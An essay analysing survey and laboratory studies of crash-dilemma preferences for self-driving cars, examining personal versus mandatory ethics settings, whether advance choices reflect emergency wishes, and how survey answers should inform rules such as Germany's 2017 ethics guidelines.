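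Frank and colleagues also found that imagining oneself as the passenger instead of the pedestrian multiplied the odds of choosing to sacrifice the pedestrians by 2.9. Having two passengers instead of one had a somewhat smaller effect, multiplying the odds by 2.2, while having four multiplied them by 4.6.

Where the passenger sat also had a large effect, though there is much less reason for it to matter. In one of the online surveys, the passenger sat either in the front left seat or in the back of a self-driving car with no steering wheel. Among people in the passenger's role, 18.4% chose to kill the pedestrian when they were in the front and 44.9% when they were in the back. Each group had only about 50 people, but the effect across all three roles was statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people hold someone in the "driver's" seat more responsible, even when that person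 controls nothing.

In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021) tested in four experiments with 1,390 people whether the number of lives at stake could override the effect of being in the passenger's or pedestrian's role. It did so only partly. People in the passenger's role remained less willing than people in the pedestrian's role to sacrifice the passenger, even to save ten pedestrians. Still, most people in the passenger's role chose to sacrifice themselves if this would save two or more pedestrians. The pattern was similar when the larger group was in the car. In one experiment, which recruited partly on a university campus, even people in the pedestrian's role preferred that the car hit them if this would save several passengers.

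Respondents might choose self-sacrifice to look good, so Mayer and colleagues ran a fifth experiment with an indirect questioning technique. In one such technique, people see a sensitive statement next to a harmless one, such as "I was born in November or December". They report only whether they agree with exactly one of the two, or with both or neither. Nobody can work out an individual's view, but researchers know roughly how many people have birthdays in those months. If that share is p and the share who agree with the sensitive statement is π, the share who answer "both or neither" is

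λ = πp + (1 − π)(1 − p),

and the researchers can solve for π. Indirect questioning gave no sign that people had exaggerated their willingness to die for others. This rules out a wish to impress the researchers, but people may still be wrong about what they would accept.

Roles made less difference in the experiments by Kallioinen and colleagues. In virtual reality, passengers were less willing than observers or pedestrians to let the car go over a cliff to spare two people on the road. When the car could avoid them by hitting a parked van, nearly all participants, whatever their role, preferred to endanger the car's occupants. Roles also had no significant effect when the car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, even though some participants stood in one of the groups. If roles simply triggered self-protection, they should have had an effect there too. Perhaps taking a role makes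 people more aware of what passengers or pedestrians in general can fairly demand.

The preference for saving more lives therefore changes fairly little when people imagine themselves in a different role, at least when one group is much larger than the other. When one passenger faces one pedestrian, or two face two at the edge of a cliff, people's answers depend much more on whether they imagine themselves as a passenger or a pedestrian.

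### The same buyers and opposite settings

The survey by Takaguchi and colleagues comes closest to studying a personal ethics setting. Respondents chose one of four programs for their own car. With no mention of family, they mostly wanted the same program for their own car as for everyone's. In Britain, 55.3% thought all cars should save the most lives, and 45.7% chose that program for their own. In Japan, 54.6% thought all cars should save pedestrians, and 56.9% chose that program for their own.

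Price made little difference to this pattern. A statistical model based on respondents' choices between cars at different prices estimated that the average British buyer would need a discount of about £3,170 to accept a car that saved its occupants instead of the most lives, and the average Japanese buyer about £6,470. These respondents look much less selfish than Bonnefon's, perhaps because Bonnefon's had just imagined the car killing them, in some cases with a relative beside them.

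Takaguchi and colleagues then asked the same people to choose again, first imagining a young family member who would often be a passenger, and then one who would often be a pedestrian.

| Setting for the respondent's own car | Britain (186 people) | Japan (346 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Save occupants, no relative mentioned | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save occupants, relative often a passenger | 57% | 40.2% |
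| Save pedestrians, no relative mentioned | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save pedestrians, relative often a pedestrian | 50% | 74.3% |

Some people must have picked opposite settings. If 57% of the British respondents chose to save occupants in one case and 50% chose to save pedestrians in the other, the two groups add up to 107% of the sample. At least 7% must belong to both:

57 + 50 − 100 = 7.

For Japan, the minimum overlap is 40.2 + 74.3 − 100 = 14.5%. That makes at least 13 people in Britain and 50 in Japan. The overlap could be much larger, up to the size of the smaller group, which is 50% in Britain and 40.2% in Japan. If the two answers were statistically independent, it would be close to 30% in both countries. The complete data are online, so anyone could count the exact number.

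### A duty to family

A father might pick "save the occupants" if his daughter rides in the back seat and "save the pedestrians" if she walks to school. He may be following one principle in both cases, to protect his child wherever she is. If he accepts that other parents may do the same, that principle could be a considered value, but his preference for either setting would not be, since it would change with how she travels.

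This defence works better for the first choice than for the second. The father's own car will often have his daughter in it, so a setting that saves occupants protects her. But his is only one of the many cars that might hit her on the way to school, so setting it to save pedestrians would protect almost only other people's children. Her safety as a pedestrian depends mostly on how other people's cars are set.

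Half of the British respondents and three-quarters of the Japanese chose that setting. Some may have reasoned that they should do for other families what they hoped other families would do for theirs. This reasoning is impartial, and a person could well still accept it on reflection. But it applies just as much when the relative is a passenger, because other families still have children on the pavement. Other respondents may have thought the question was about all cars. Takaguchi and colleagues also mention that their wording may have prompted people to change their answers, possibly to ones that seemed socially desirable.

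A general duty to family is not enough to justify even the first choice. Most people accept that a father may pull his own child out of a river before he helps two strangers, but far fewer would let him push the strangers in to save her. Choosing a program that drives on into three pedestrians seems closer to pushing than to rescuing, because the car might have spared them without his instruction. A defender could reply that the failed brakes created the danger and that the father only declines to redirect it at his own child. This reply is stronger if the car would hit the pedestrians by staying on course than if it would have to swerve into them, but a "save the occupants" setting covers both cases.

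### What the arguments for and against owner choice assume

One argument for personal settings appeals to autonomy. In *Technology as Moral Proxy* (2014), the philosopher Jason Millar compared engineers who build in an answer to a deeply personal moral question with doctors who decide for their patients. The comparison assumes that the owner has her own view for the engineers to override. It fits best when an owner tells her car to sacrifice her, because she is risking her own life, as a patient does when she refuses treatment. An owner who tells it to protect her no matter who else is harmed is deciding about other people's lives, and medical consent gives patients no such power.

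The designers of the "Ethical Knob" make a similar assumption in *Accidents Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, where they describe the car as only carrying out the user's ethical choice. According to *Achieving Ethical Algorithmic Behaviour in the Internet-of-Things* (2019), a review of work on ethics in connected devices, the knob lets the passenger choose an altruistic, egoistic or impartial mode, or a point between them. But passengers may not have an ethical position for the car to carry out if they would turn the knob one way after thinking about a child in the car and the other way after thinking about a child on the street.

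Lin objected in 2014 that an owner who picks a setting can foresee whom it will hurt, so she may be responsible for the injury in a way that a panicking driver is not. This objection does not depend on whether owners' values are stable, because a sincere and settled preference would not excuse her and might make her more responsible.

The argument for a mandatory setting draws on the social dilemma. Gogoll and Müller, whose terms for the two kinds of setting Bracanović uses, defended the mandatory kind in 2017. As the 2019 review summarises it, society might be worst off if each person chose the selfish setting, and better off if everyone had to use the one that minimises harm. The argument requires only that owners favour some people over others, though it seems to assume that they are selfish. Parents who care nothing for their own safety but put their children first would face the same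 dilemma, with the child's safety in place of their own. When Takaguchi's respondents chose without a family in mind, fewer than a quarter in either country chose to save occupants, but most of the British respondents did so once they imagined a young relative as a passenger.

Takaguchi and colleagues defend personal settings on different grounds. They argue that if driverless cars prevent most crashes, the number of people who buy one matters most, and any mandatory setting would put some buyers off. Before reading about the settings, 74% of the British respondents and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy such a car. Under the most popular mandatory setting in each country, the figures were 47% and 60%. About 77% of the British and 79% of the Japanese were willing to buy a car with at least one of the three settings, which suggests that offering a choice would win back most of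 the lost buyers.

This argument would hold even if owners picked their settings on a whim, because it relies on the number of sales. But the survey did not ask how likely people were to buy a car if every other owner could choose too. Someone willing to set her own car to save pedestrians may hesitate to buy one once she learns that her neighbour's car will save its occupants. Compulsion may also explain less of the drop from 74% to 47% than it seems to, since describing whom a car would kill could put people off buying it whatever its setting.

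### Menus and defaults

A real buyer would choose from the manufacturer's menu, probably with one option already selected. Takaguchi's menu had no option to brake hard and stay in lane, which respondents in other surveys liked. If a manufacturer dropped "save the most lives", the 45.7% of British respondents who picked it would have to choose another option. Depending on their choices, the share choosing to save occupants could range from 23% to 69%, or go higher if some who had picked the random option also switched. The company could then advertise either setting as the one most customers wanted.

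The settings would also differ less in practice than their names suggest. "Save the most lives" would send a car with one passenger into the barrier to spare three pedestrians, just as "save pedestrians" would. But it would send a car with four passengers into a single pedestrian, as "save occupants" would. A commuter who drives alone and a parent driving three children could therefore both choose "save the most lives" and get nearly opposite results. A dial would have a different problem, because people who are unsure may settle on the middle, as many Moral Machine visitors did with the sliders.

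No published study appears to have tested default ethics settings. Many visitors left at least one slider where the website had put it, so car buyers may also keep the setting they are given. *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings* proposes mandated defaults that buyers could change, but for those who never open the menu, the default would in practice be mandatory.

An experiment could estimate how many buyers would keep whatever setting the manufacturer chose. Researchers would give half the participants a car that saves its occupants by default and the other half a car that saves the most lives, then let everyone change the setting. Suppose that 60% of the first group and 25% of the second ended up with the occupant-saving setting. If nobody chose a setting just to defy the default, about 25% of people would choose to save occupants under either default, 40% would reject that setting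 under either default, and the remaining 35% would keep the default they were given.

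## Whether a choice made in advance speaks for a person in an emergency

A buyer may choose her car's ethics setting years before an emergency. Those who defend personal ethics settings assume that the choice will still represent her when the brakes fail. Whether it does depends on whether "what she would want in an emergency" means what she would do by reflex, what she would wish at that moment, or what she would endorse afterwards.

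Suppose a woman is riding alone in a self-driving car when its brakes fail. Three people are on the crossing ahead. Hitting the concrete barrier on the right at this speed would break her legs but not kill her. A man is waiting for a bus on the pavement to the left. If she had a steering wheel, she would jerk it left, away from the people and the concrete, before noticing the man. A second later she sees him and cannot bear to hit him, but she is also terrified of the barrier, so she wishes the car would go straight and the three people would jump clear. A month later, whatever the car did, she thinks it should have hit the barrier, because her broken legs would have healed.

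Her reflex, her wish and her later view each favour a different manoeuvre. The usual crash dilemma would hide some of this difference because it offers only two options, so at least two of the three would have to favour the same one.

A driver's reflex in an emergency is a weaker guide to her values than either the choice she made in advance or the wish she would have at the time. *A Deeper Look at Autonomous Vehicle Ethics* (Rhim, Lee and colleagues, 2021) argues that we cannot hold drivers morally accountable for instinctive reactions made within about two seconds. If a reflex reflects too little of a driver's judgement for us to blame her for it, we also shouldn't design her car around it. It is harder to decide whether her earlier choice should overrule what she would want during the emergency.

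### Calm choices and frightened ones

Rawls set aside judgements that people make while frightened or when they stand to gain, and both conditions apply to a passenger heading for a barrier. A buyer in a showroom has time to think about the people on the crossing, whom a terrified passenger may hardly consider. People already give calm choices priority over later ones. A man who hands his car keys to a friend before he starts drinking wants the friend to follow that sober decision whatever he says when drunk, and the friend who keeps the keys is respecting his wishes.

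But the man has probably been drunk before, so he knows what he is overruling. Hardly any car buyers have been seconds from death or from killing someone. A buyer doesn't know the facts of the crash in advance, such as how many people will be on the road, but the car's sensors can detect some of those facts, and her setting can depend on them. She also doesn't know how much she will want to live, or what it would be like to watch her car run into three people. The sensors can't supply that knowledge, and it may be exactly what she needs to choose well.

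Being calm does not guarantee that a person thinks carefully, either. Rhim and colleagues describe the social intuitionist model, an influential theory in moral psychology which holds that people reach moral judgements through quick intuitions and reason mainly to justify them afterwards. If this is right, the setting a buyer chooses may reflect a gut reaction that the buyer then justified. The choice would still be free of terror, but that is a smaller advantage than the argument for calm choices suggests.

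An emergency teaches a person something and distorts her judgment at the same time. The woman in the car may have learned how much her life matters to her while being unable to think about the three strangers. One way to separate the two effects is to ask her later, when she is calm but remembers what it was like. Her original choice was the right one to follow if she is glad that the car ignored her wish, but not if she says she would never have picked that setting had she known what the emergency would be like.

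Later endorsement is therefore the best of the three standards, but it has faults. A survivor whose car killed three people to save her has a strong motive to believe the car was right. Or she might feel so guilty that she condemns a rule she would otherwise accept. If the car sacrifices its passenger, she is not alive to endorse or reject the rule.

### Virtual reality and time limits

Researchers can bring crash dilemmas closer to an emergency by making them more lifelike or giving people less time to choose. Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues did both in *How does the method change what we measure?* (2019). Their participants, mostly students, chose which of two obstacles on the road ahead to spare. The obstacles were people of different ages and sexes and, in the first of two studies, animals.

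In the first study, 43 people wore virtual-reality headsets and had about four seconds to answer, while 42 sat at an ordinary screen with no time limit. Everyone saw some dilemmas as a rendered street viewed from the driver's seat and others as text on a grey background. In the second study, all 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or 1.2 to 1.6 seconds to answer.

Participants made much the same choices in every format. They spared children in about 90% of the cases involving them, elderly people in about 10%, and women in about 60%. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that text and virtual reality measure very similar things, at least for traffic dilemmas. The researchers note that earlier experiments with classic trolley cases found large differences between the two, perhaps because those cases set one moral principle against another, while traffic dilemmas mostly involve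 comparing victims.

One difference was that participants in the second study valued elderly people more when they saw a figure than when they read the word "elderly". The word may have led participants to consider only the person's age, or the figures may have looked younger than the researchers intended.

People's answers agreed whether they had four seconds or unlimited time, but this is only weak evidence that a person would choose the same way in a hurry as after calm reflection. People with unlimited time gave between 72% and 82% of their answers within four seconds, so the experiment mainly compared quick answers with other quick answers.

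Under the shortest limit, which is closest to a real driver's reaction time, the preference for the young over the old weakened by roughly a third on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. If participants had simply been running out of time, more cars would have stayed in their original lane, but that did not happen. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether people had pressed the wrong button or misread a figure, or whether the limit had cut short their moral evaluation. Pressing the wrong button would not change a person's values, but someone whose evaluation was cut short may not have reached a verdict.

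A milder limit had a small overall effect in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, a survey of 406 people. Each person judged eight crashes from pictures, as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and about half of them had at most 15 seconds per crash. They could let the car continue, make it swerve, which spared the pedestrians and endangered the passengers, or express no preference. The published counts give these shares in favour of swerving:

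| Imagined role | 15-second limit | No limit |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger | 60.5% | 65.9% |
| Pedestrian | 65.8% | 61.6% |
| Observer | 66.9% | 54.8% |
| Everyone | 64.4% | 60.8% |

The researchers report that time pressure made people more likely to swerve, and suggest that swerving is the instinctive response to an object in the road. The effect was barely significant (p = 0.047). Their analysis also appears to treat each person's eight answers as if they came from eight different people, which makes chance results look more convincing than they are.

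The breakdown by role also fits the explanation badly. The increase came mainly from observers, while passengers in a hurry were less willing to swerve than passengers with time to think. This difference among passengers would be expected if haste made people protect themselves, and it agrees with Frank and colleagues' finding that extra time narrows the gap between passengers' and pedestrians' answers. But each group had fewer than 75 people, so the five-point drop among passengers could easily be due to chance.

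Fifteen seconds is also a long time in a crash. The researchers chose the limit because people in a trial run had taken 15.5 seconds on average, so it put many respondents under little pressure. Neither experiment put anyone in danger, and in the one by Sütfeld and colleagues, participants could not choose to sacrifice themselves. The experiments therefore provide some evidence about how deciding quickly affects people's choices, but almost none about how fear does.

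### Choices with apparently real victims

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) gave people a decision that seemed to have real victims. The 192 Belgian students entered a laboratory one at a time and saw an electroshock machine wired to two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. An experimenter explained that the five mice would get a very painful but non-lethal shock when a 20-second timer ran out, unless the student pressed a button to redirect it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

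Only 16% of the people who faced the mice declined to redirect the shock, compared with 34% of those who read the description. People were more willing to harm one mouse to spare five when the choice seemed real.

In Medical Xpress' *People make different moral choices in imagined versus real-life situations* (2018), Bostyn says that students who pressed the button often seemed apologetic afterwards. He suggests that people answering a hypothetical question can pick the most socially acceptable answer because they will not have to live with the result. But an apology does not show that the students would have reversed their decision, since someone can believe she did the right thing and still be sorry for the mouse.

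The gap between 34% and 16% warrants caution. Laboratory participants were on average 55% sure that no shock would come, though only 12 were certain of it, and most felt very uncomfortable. Leaving out the sceptics did not change the results. The two groups also differed in when they answered ten other sacrificial dilemmas. The hypothetical group did so immediately before the mouse question, while the laboratory group had done so a week or two earlier. The order of trolley cases can change people's verdicts, so part of the gap may come from what the hypothetical group had just read.

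Bostyn and colleagues also tested whether answers to the ten dilemmas predicted what each student chose. Students who had been more willing to sacrifice one person for several were more likely to say they would redirect the hypothetical shock. The answers did not significantly predict decisions about the real mice, but they did predict how much students doubted those decisions and how uncomfortable they felt.

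If this held for cars, it would count against personal ethics settings, because a buyer's answer would reveal how she would feel about a crash decision but not what she would decide. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differ. Two critics, Evans and Brandt, tested the difference directly and found it was not significant. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study had too few participants to settle the matter.

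Later research has found some connection between what people say and what they do. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, describes the results of the work with mice as mixed. He also reports his own experiment, which is especially relevant to a setting chosen years in advance. He gave 15 new trolley dilemmas with money at stake to 301 people who had answered hypothetical ones four or five years earlier. The drawings showed bags of money on the tracks, and a runaway trolley would destroy whichever bags it hit. Each bag represented another participant's one-dollar bonus.

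People whose earlier answers had always saved the greater number were about 13 percentage points more likely than others to save the greater number of bonuses every time. The link is modest, but it had lasted about as long as many people keep a car. The difference fell to 7 points and was only marginally significant when Dickinson limited the analysis to dilemmas with at least one bonus on each track. Those dilemmas most resemble a crash dilemma, because someone loses whatever the participant does. The stakes were also much lower than in a crash, since participants could save only dollars.

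Bostyn and others have since repeated the shock experiment with human beings. In the two studies of *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), 794 participants decided whether a painful electric shock would go to two people or to a third person instead, and this time the shocks were real. According to the paper's abstract, answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted these choices. Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, an article for general readers.

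Participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third switched. Bostyn adds that the first decision gave no information about the second, which sounds incompatible with two-thirds of people repeating it. Both can be true if most people favoured the same option in both rounds. If 79% chose it each time and the two choices were independent, the share who switched would be

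2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 33%.

Most of those who switched said they wanted to share the pain more fairly among the three, not that they regretted their first choice after seeing what a shock looked like. One told the researchers, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before." These people may have stood by their first choice and thought it gave them a reason to choose differently the next time. An owner's car will probably never face a second unavoidable crash, so this reason matters more to someone writing a rule for thousands of cars.

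Other participants thought two people who suffer together are better off than one who suffers alone, or did not want to be responsible for choosing a victim. A menu with "save occupants", "save pedestrians" and "save the most lives" has no option that reflects these concerns. A person with these concerns would have to choose a setting that leaves out part of what would motivate her in the emergency.

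Real victims seem to have made the Belgian students more concerned with the greater number. But none of the students risked a shock themselves, and having something to gain may make people more selfish. Bostyn and colleagues cite an experiment by FeldmanHall and colleagues (2012), who found people more willing to hurt others for money when the money and the harm were real than when they were imaginary. A passenger in a crash would face both real victims and a personal stake, and these studies can't show which would have the stronger influence.

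### What experiments cannot reach

Experimenters cannot ethically make people believe they are about to die to learn whom they would save. They also need the consent of anyone they harm, and someone who has agreed to a shock is no longer an innocent bystander, which is why Bostyn and colleagues used mice in 2018. The later experiment has this weakness because the people who received the shocks were volunteers, whereas pedestrians have not agreed to be hit.

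Judgements made after a crash are just as hard to study. In *Let the Driver off the Hook?*, Kuhn, Reit and colleagues (2024) tried to approximate them with 33 people from a university. After eight minutes in a simulated self-driving car, participants looked at drawings of an emergency in which a child runs into the road. They imagined four endings, in which the car killed them by swerving into a truck, killed an elderly pedestrian, killed the child, or stopped in time. After each ending, they rated their emotions, their well-being and their intention to use such a car.

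Average well-being was 2.3 when participants imagined their own death or the child's, 2.7 when they imagined the elderly person's, and 4.6 when nobody died. Among the three fatal endings, only the difference between the child and the elderly person was statistically significant. Intention to use a self-driving car hardly depended on who died, ranging from 3.2 to 3.4, but it was 5.0 when the car stopped in time. The researchers also recorded some participants' faces and others' brain activity, but found no significant differences.

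These ratings are people's predictions of how they would feel, made in comfort a few minutes after a simulated drive. One of them can't be a prediction, because a person who dies in a crash has no well-being afterward. Interviews with survivors of real crashes would be better evidence, but they would leave out everyone who died, and each survivor would know only how one outcome felt.

If researchers could record what someone does, wishes and later thinks in every possible emergency, they would know exactly where her calm choices differ from her frightened ones. But they would still need an argument about which choices her car should follow.

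### Certain deaths and risky manoeuvres

A real emergency would be not only more frightening than the case the buyer considered but also less certain, because surveys state who will die and a real car can only estimate it. The Moral Machine team acknowledged in 2018 that it was technologically unrealistic to assume that a car identifies every character and predicts every death with certainty, but said they needed this assumption to keep the project manageable.

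This can make a survey answer a poor guide to what someone would want. Suppose the woman is heading for three pedestrians again, and this time the barrier might kill her. Let q be the chance that she dies if the car hits the barrier, and p the chance that each pedestrian dies if it drives on. Let w be the number of strangers' deaths that she considers as bad as her own. If she weighs each death by its probability, she wants the car to hit the barrier when

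w × q < 3 × p.

In a standard crash dilemma, p and q are both 1, so she accepts the barrier if w is less than 3. A person who counts everyone equally (w = 1) and one who counts herself five times over (w = 5) will give opposite answers, and a survey would record a moral disagreement. Now consider two more realistic crashes:

| Chance that the barrier kills her (q) | Chance that each pedestrian dies (p) | She wants the barrier if | Equal weight (w = 1) | Five times over (w = 5) |
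|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | w is below 15 | Barrier | Barrier |
| 70% | 20% | w is below 0.86 | Drive on | Drive on |

The two people agree in both cases. In the first, hitting the barrier is so much safer that even the more selfish person accepts it. In the second, the pedestrians are so likely to escape that driving on would be expected to kill fewer people. But if a menu described only certain deaths, the more selfish person would choose "save occupants" and the other would choose "save the most lives". A car that strictly applied "save occupants" would then drive on in the first case, against the wishes of the owner who chose that setting.

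The formula also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that people treat certain death as just the highest level of risk. Someone might accept a one in ten chance of dying to save two strangers but refuse certain death no matter how many it would save.

Meder and colleagues (2019) tested judgements about crashes under risk, where people know the probabilities of the outcomes, and under uncertainty, where they do not. According to the summary in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, people's preferences varied more under risk, which makes sense because people who know the odds can respond to them. More people favoured swerving under uncertainty than under risk, which is a little surprising because the same participants wanted cars to stay in their lane and brake hard by default.

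An owner can understand the default of staying in lane and braking while still in the showroom, without knowing p and q, so her advance choice covers a real emergency about as well as the one she imagined.

### Whether crash dilemmas are the wrong cases

In 2016, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids objected to comparing trolley cases with crash software because the two differ in three ways. First, a person at a trolley switch faces an immediate choice with few things to consider, while many people decide together, and in advance, how cars will behave. Second, trolley cases leave out moral and legal responsibility, which matters a great deal after a real crash. Third, the outcomes in trolley cases are given as certain, while crash software operates under risk and uncertainty.

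The last difference is the strongest objection to personal ethics settings, for the reasons in the table. The objection about timing is weaker because an owner who chooses a setting also decides in advance, which puts her closer to the programmers' position than to the bystander's. Responsibility is a problem for surveys because they usually leave out who caused the danger. A pedestrian who ran into the road has a different claim on the passenger from one who is about to be hit by a badly maintained car.

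Johannes Himmelreich, another philosopher, argued in 2018 that the technical assumptions behind trolley cases are in tension, because the car must have lost too much control to avoid a collision but kept enough to choose whom it hits. Such cases are possible, since a car can lose its brakes and still steer, but these requirements make them rare. He recommended studying mundane situations instead, such as how a car should approach a crossing when it cannot see everyone near it. Cars meet these situations constantly, and they involve moral choices too, because driving more slowly is safer for pedestrians but makes trips longer.

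*Contextualizing sacrificial dilemmas within Covid-19 for the study of moral judgment* describes a related complaint from psychologists. Bauman and colleagues argued that sacrificial dilemmas lack three kinds of realism. They lack experimental realism if participants do not find them engaging or take them seriously, mundane realism if they resemble nothing in daily life, and psychological realism if they do not prompt the kind of thinking that people use outside the laboratory. Virtual reality may improve experimental realism by making an improbable crash more vivid, but it does not improve mundane realism, because the crash is still unfamiliar.

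The worry about thinking is the most relevant to considered values. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* describes two ways it might arise. Mental habits that work well in everyday settings may work badly in strange ones, or a strange case may lead people to use strategies they would not normally use. The paper also offers some reassurance. Earlier work by the same researchers found the usual pattern of trolley judgements when the harm was the loss of a job, income or property, so the pattern doesn't depend on the cases being about death.

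### Choices about everyday driving

NC State's *A New Test to Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions?* (2025) reports a study of more ordinary cases by Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues. They gave 274 people with advanced degrees in philosophy short descriptions of low-stakes traffic situations and asked how morally acceptable each driver's conduct was. The descriptions varied the driver's character or intentions, whether the driver followed the traffic rules, and the outcome. All three influenced the judgements. The researchers found no sign that utilitarians, who judge acts by their results, weighed these factors differently from philosophers who put more emphasis on duties or character.

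Veljko Dubljević, one of the researchers, concludes in the press release that the findings can be generalised. This goes too far for a sample of only philosophers, and failing to detect a difference between schools doesn't prove there is none. It is also unclear how a car could use the results, since software doesn't have the kind of character or intentions that respondents judged in drivers. Still, philosophers with opposed moral theories showed no detectable disagreement about everyday driving, although trolley cases are famous for dividing them.

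Everyday choices also affect how many emergencies happen. Dubljević gives the example of driving five miles an hour over the limit. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car at 35 miles an hour needs about 36% more road to brake to a stop than a car at 30. An owner who chooses a cautious driving style lowers the risk to both her passengers and pedestrians on every trip, and seldom has to rank one group above the other.

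The argument that a calm chooser does not know what is at stake is much weaker for everyday driving settings than for choices about whom to sacrifice in a crash, because only the everyday settings give an owner practice. A woman who sets her car to slow down near schools finds out within a week how much longer her trips take and how it feels to pass a group of children at that speed. If she dislikes the result, she can change the setting, and she will make this second choice both calmly and from experience.

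## How much weight survey answers can carry in rules for vehicles

A government may turn to surveys before imposing a mandatory ethics setting on every car, because it can't try the setting out first as an owner can try a driving style for a week and then change it. It could use the answers to predict public reaction, inform a debate, rule out some policies, or set the rule itself. Each use leaves less room than the one before to correct a hasty answer, so the answers need to be more considered.

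### Predicting public reaction

Forecasting public anger does not require considered judgements. If a car spares an old man and kills a child, most people will react to the headline without much reflection, and a survey of unreflective answers may predict their reaction better than a careful discussion would. Individuals can change their answers from week to week with little effect on the forecast, as long as the totals stay the same.

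According to Paulo and colleagues, Awad and colleagues mostly wanted policymakers to be "at least cognizant" of national differences in moral preferences, so that the public would accept the rules. Policymakers can know about these preferences without being bound by them.

The forecast may still fail if the survey differs too much from a real crash. Moral Machine users learned little except who would die. People reading about a crash in the newspaper would also learn how fast the car was going, what the law required and whether the maker had ignored a fault. They might be far angrier about a skipped brake inspection than about the victim's age.

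### Informing debate

Hasty survey answers can be useful in a debate if someone has the chance to challenge them. Jean-François Bonnefon, who worked on the Moral Machine, sees nothing wrong with trusting well-informed specialists. But in a passage quoted by Paulo and colleagues, he finds it unfortunate that a German ethics commission gave citizens no chance to state their preferences, especially where the specialists disagreed. People also need to know something about the subject. *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020), a report for the European Commission, recommended public participation to improve people's understanding of data and algorithms.

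The philosopher John Harris rejected even this use in a 2020 critique, which Paulo and colleagues discuss at length. He compares the Moral Machine project to finding out whether the world is flat by asking people what they would like the answer to be. His legal objection draws on an English case of 1884, in which the court rejected necessity as a defence to murder for two shipwrecked sailors who had killed their comatose cabin boy to save themselves and a third man. Harris infers that a car may not expose innocent road users to death just to protect its occupants from danger. He also objects that public morality develops slowly, through history, literature and experience, while Moral Machine users answered instantly, as if playing a computer game.

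Paulo and colleagues accept some criticisms of the Moral Machine's method but think Harris goes too far. Parliaments can change the law, and when they do, they may consider the majority's preferences within the limits of constitutional rights. English judges moved somewhat away from the old position when they allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, which meant killing the weaker one. The sailors made a single decision in an emergency, while a legislature regulates a whole class of foreseeable crashes.

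These are good answers to the legal objection, but the reply to the other objection is weaker. Paulo and colleagues point out that researchers have not found philosophers' moral intuitions to be more reliable than laypeople's. That is a reason to trust philosophers less, but it does not make a layperson's quick answer any more considered. A better reply is that people can debate survey answers without treating them as conclusions. For example, the finding that people favour executives over homeless people could start a useful argument about whether cars should do the same.

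Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2020), whom Paulo and colleagues cite with approval, would filter public preferences through ethical theory before using them. This resembles reflective equilibrium carried out by a society instead of one person. Any plausible filter would remove the Moral Machine respondents' preference for sparing dogs over criminals. The preference for sparing the young is harder to judge, because it fits a theory that counts years of life but conflicts with one that gives every person an equal claim. If experts choose the theory, they may in effect decide whether that preference shapes the rules.

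### Setting limits

A limit rules out a policy whatever its other merits, so it also binds people who would have liked that policy. The objection behind it should therefore be one that people can give reasons for and would still hold after reflection. But people can be sure of what they reject without ranking all the other options. For example, a woman who can't decide whether a car should save its passenger or a pedestrian may have no doubt that their incomes should not matter.

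Germany set limits of this kind without a survey. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) had 14 members, among them lawyers, philosophers, car executives and a bishop, and published 20 rules. Rules 7 and 9 deal with unavoidable crashes:

| Rule | Related survey results |
|---|---|
| 7: Cars must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people | Moral Machine users spared humans over pets in 79% of choices |
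| 9: No distinctions by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution | Users spared the young in 74.5% of choices and women in 56%, but most of Bigman and Gray's respondents preferred equal treatment when they could choose it |
| 9: No offsetting of victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable | Users spared the larger group in 75.5% of choices |
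| 9: People involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice those who are not involved | Users spared pedestrians over passengers in 55% of choices |

Rule 7 agrees with the public. Whether the ban on distinctions by age does depends on how researchers ask.

Rule 9 is difficult to interpret on numbers because it forbids trading victims off and then allows programming that reduces injuries. One way to reconcile the two is to distinguish a general policy, which lowers everyone's risk before anybody knows who will be in a crash, from a comparison of particular people already in danger. The last part of the rule can conflict with what most respondents want. Suppose a car with four passengers can avoid a fatal collision with a barrier only by killing one pedestrian on the pavement. Hitting the pedestrian would save the most lives, but rule 9 appears to forbid it because the pedestrian had no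 part in creating the risk.

In Rule 8, the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving held that nobody can standardise a genuine choice between one human life and another, because it depends on the actual situation. In Germany, a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully, but a court may later decide that he was not to blame in the circumstances. A programmer has to decide beforehand, without knowing the circumstances. This counts against both personal and mandatory ethics settings, even if the survey answers behind them were fully considered.

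Paulo and colleagues add that, on a conservative view of German criminal law, the killing is excusable only if the person whose own life is at stake makes the decision. A programmer could not use this excuse, and an owner who picked "save occupants" in a showroom might struggle to, since nothing was threatening her when she chose. But they also think it would be a serious loss to let two people die when a car could have saved one, only to keep the law blameless. They suggest that a state's duty to protect life may even oblige it to choose.

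The 2017 rules were recommendations, and the German government adopted a plan to implement them that August, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's notice *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving* (2017). The European Union's 2022 rules contain the same ban on weighing people by personal characteristics, so a European regulator could not follow a majority for sparing the young without a change in the law. Survey answers could most influence European law on how much the number of people at risk should matter, because the 2022 rules leave that question open and the answers to it are the steadiest. Paulo and colleagues describe German regulation of such dilemmas as still ambiguous.

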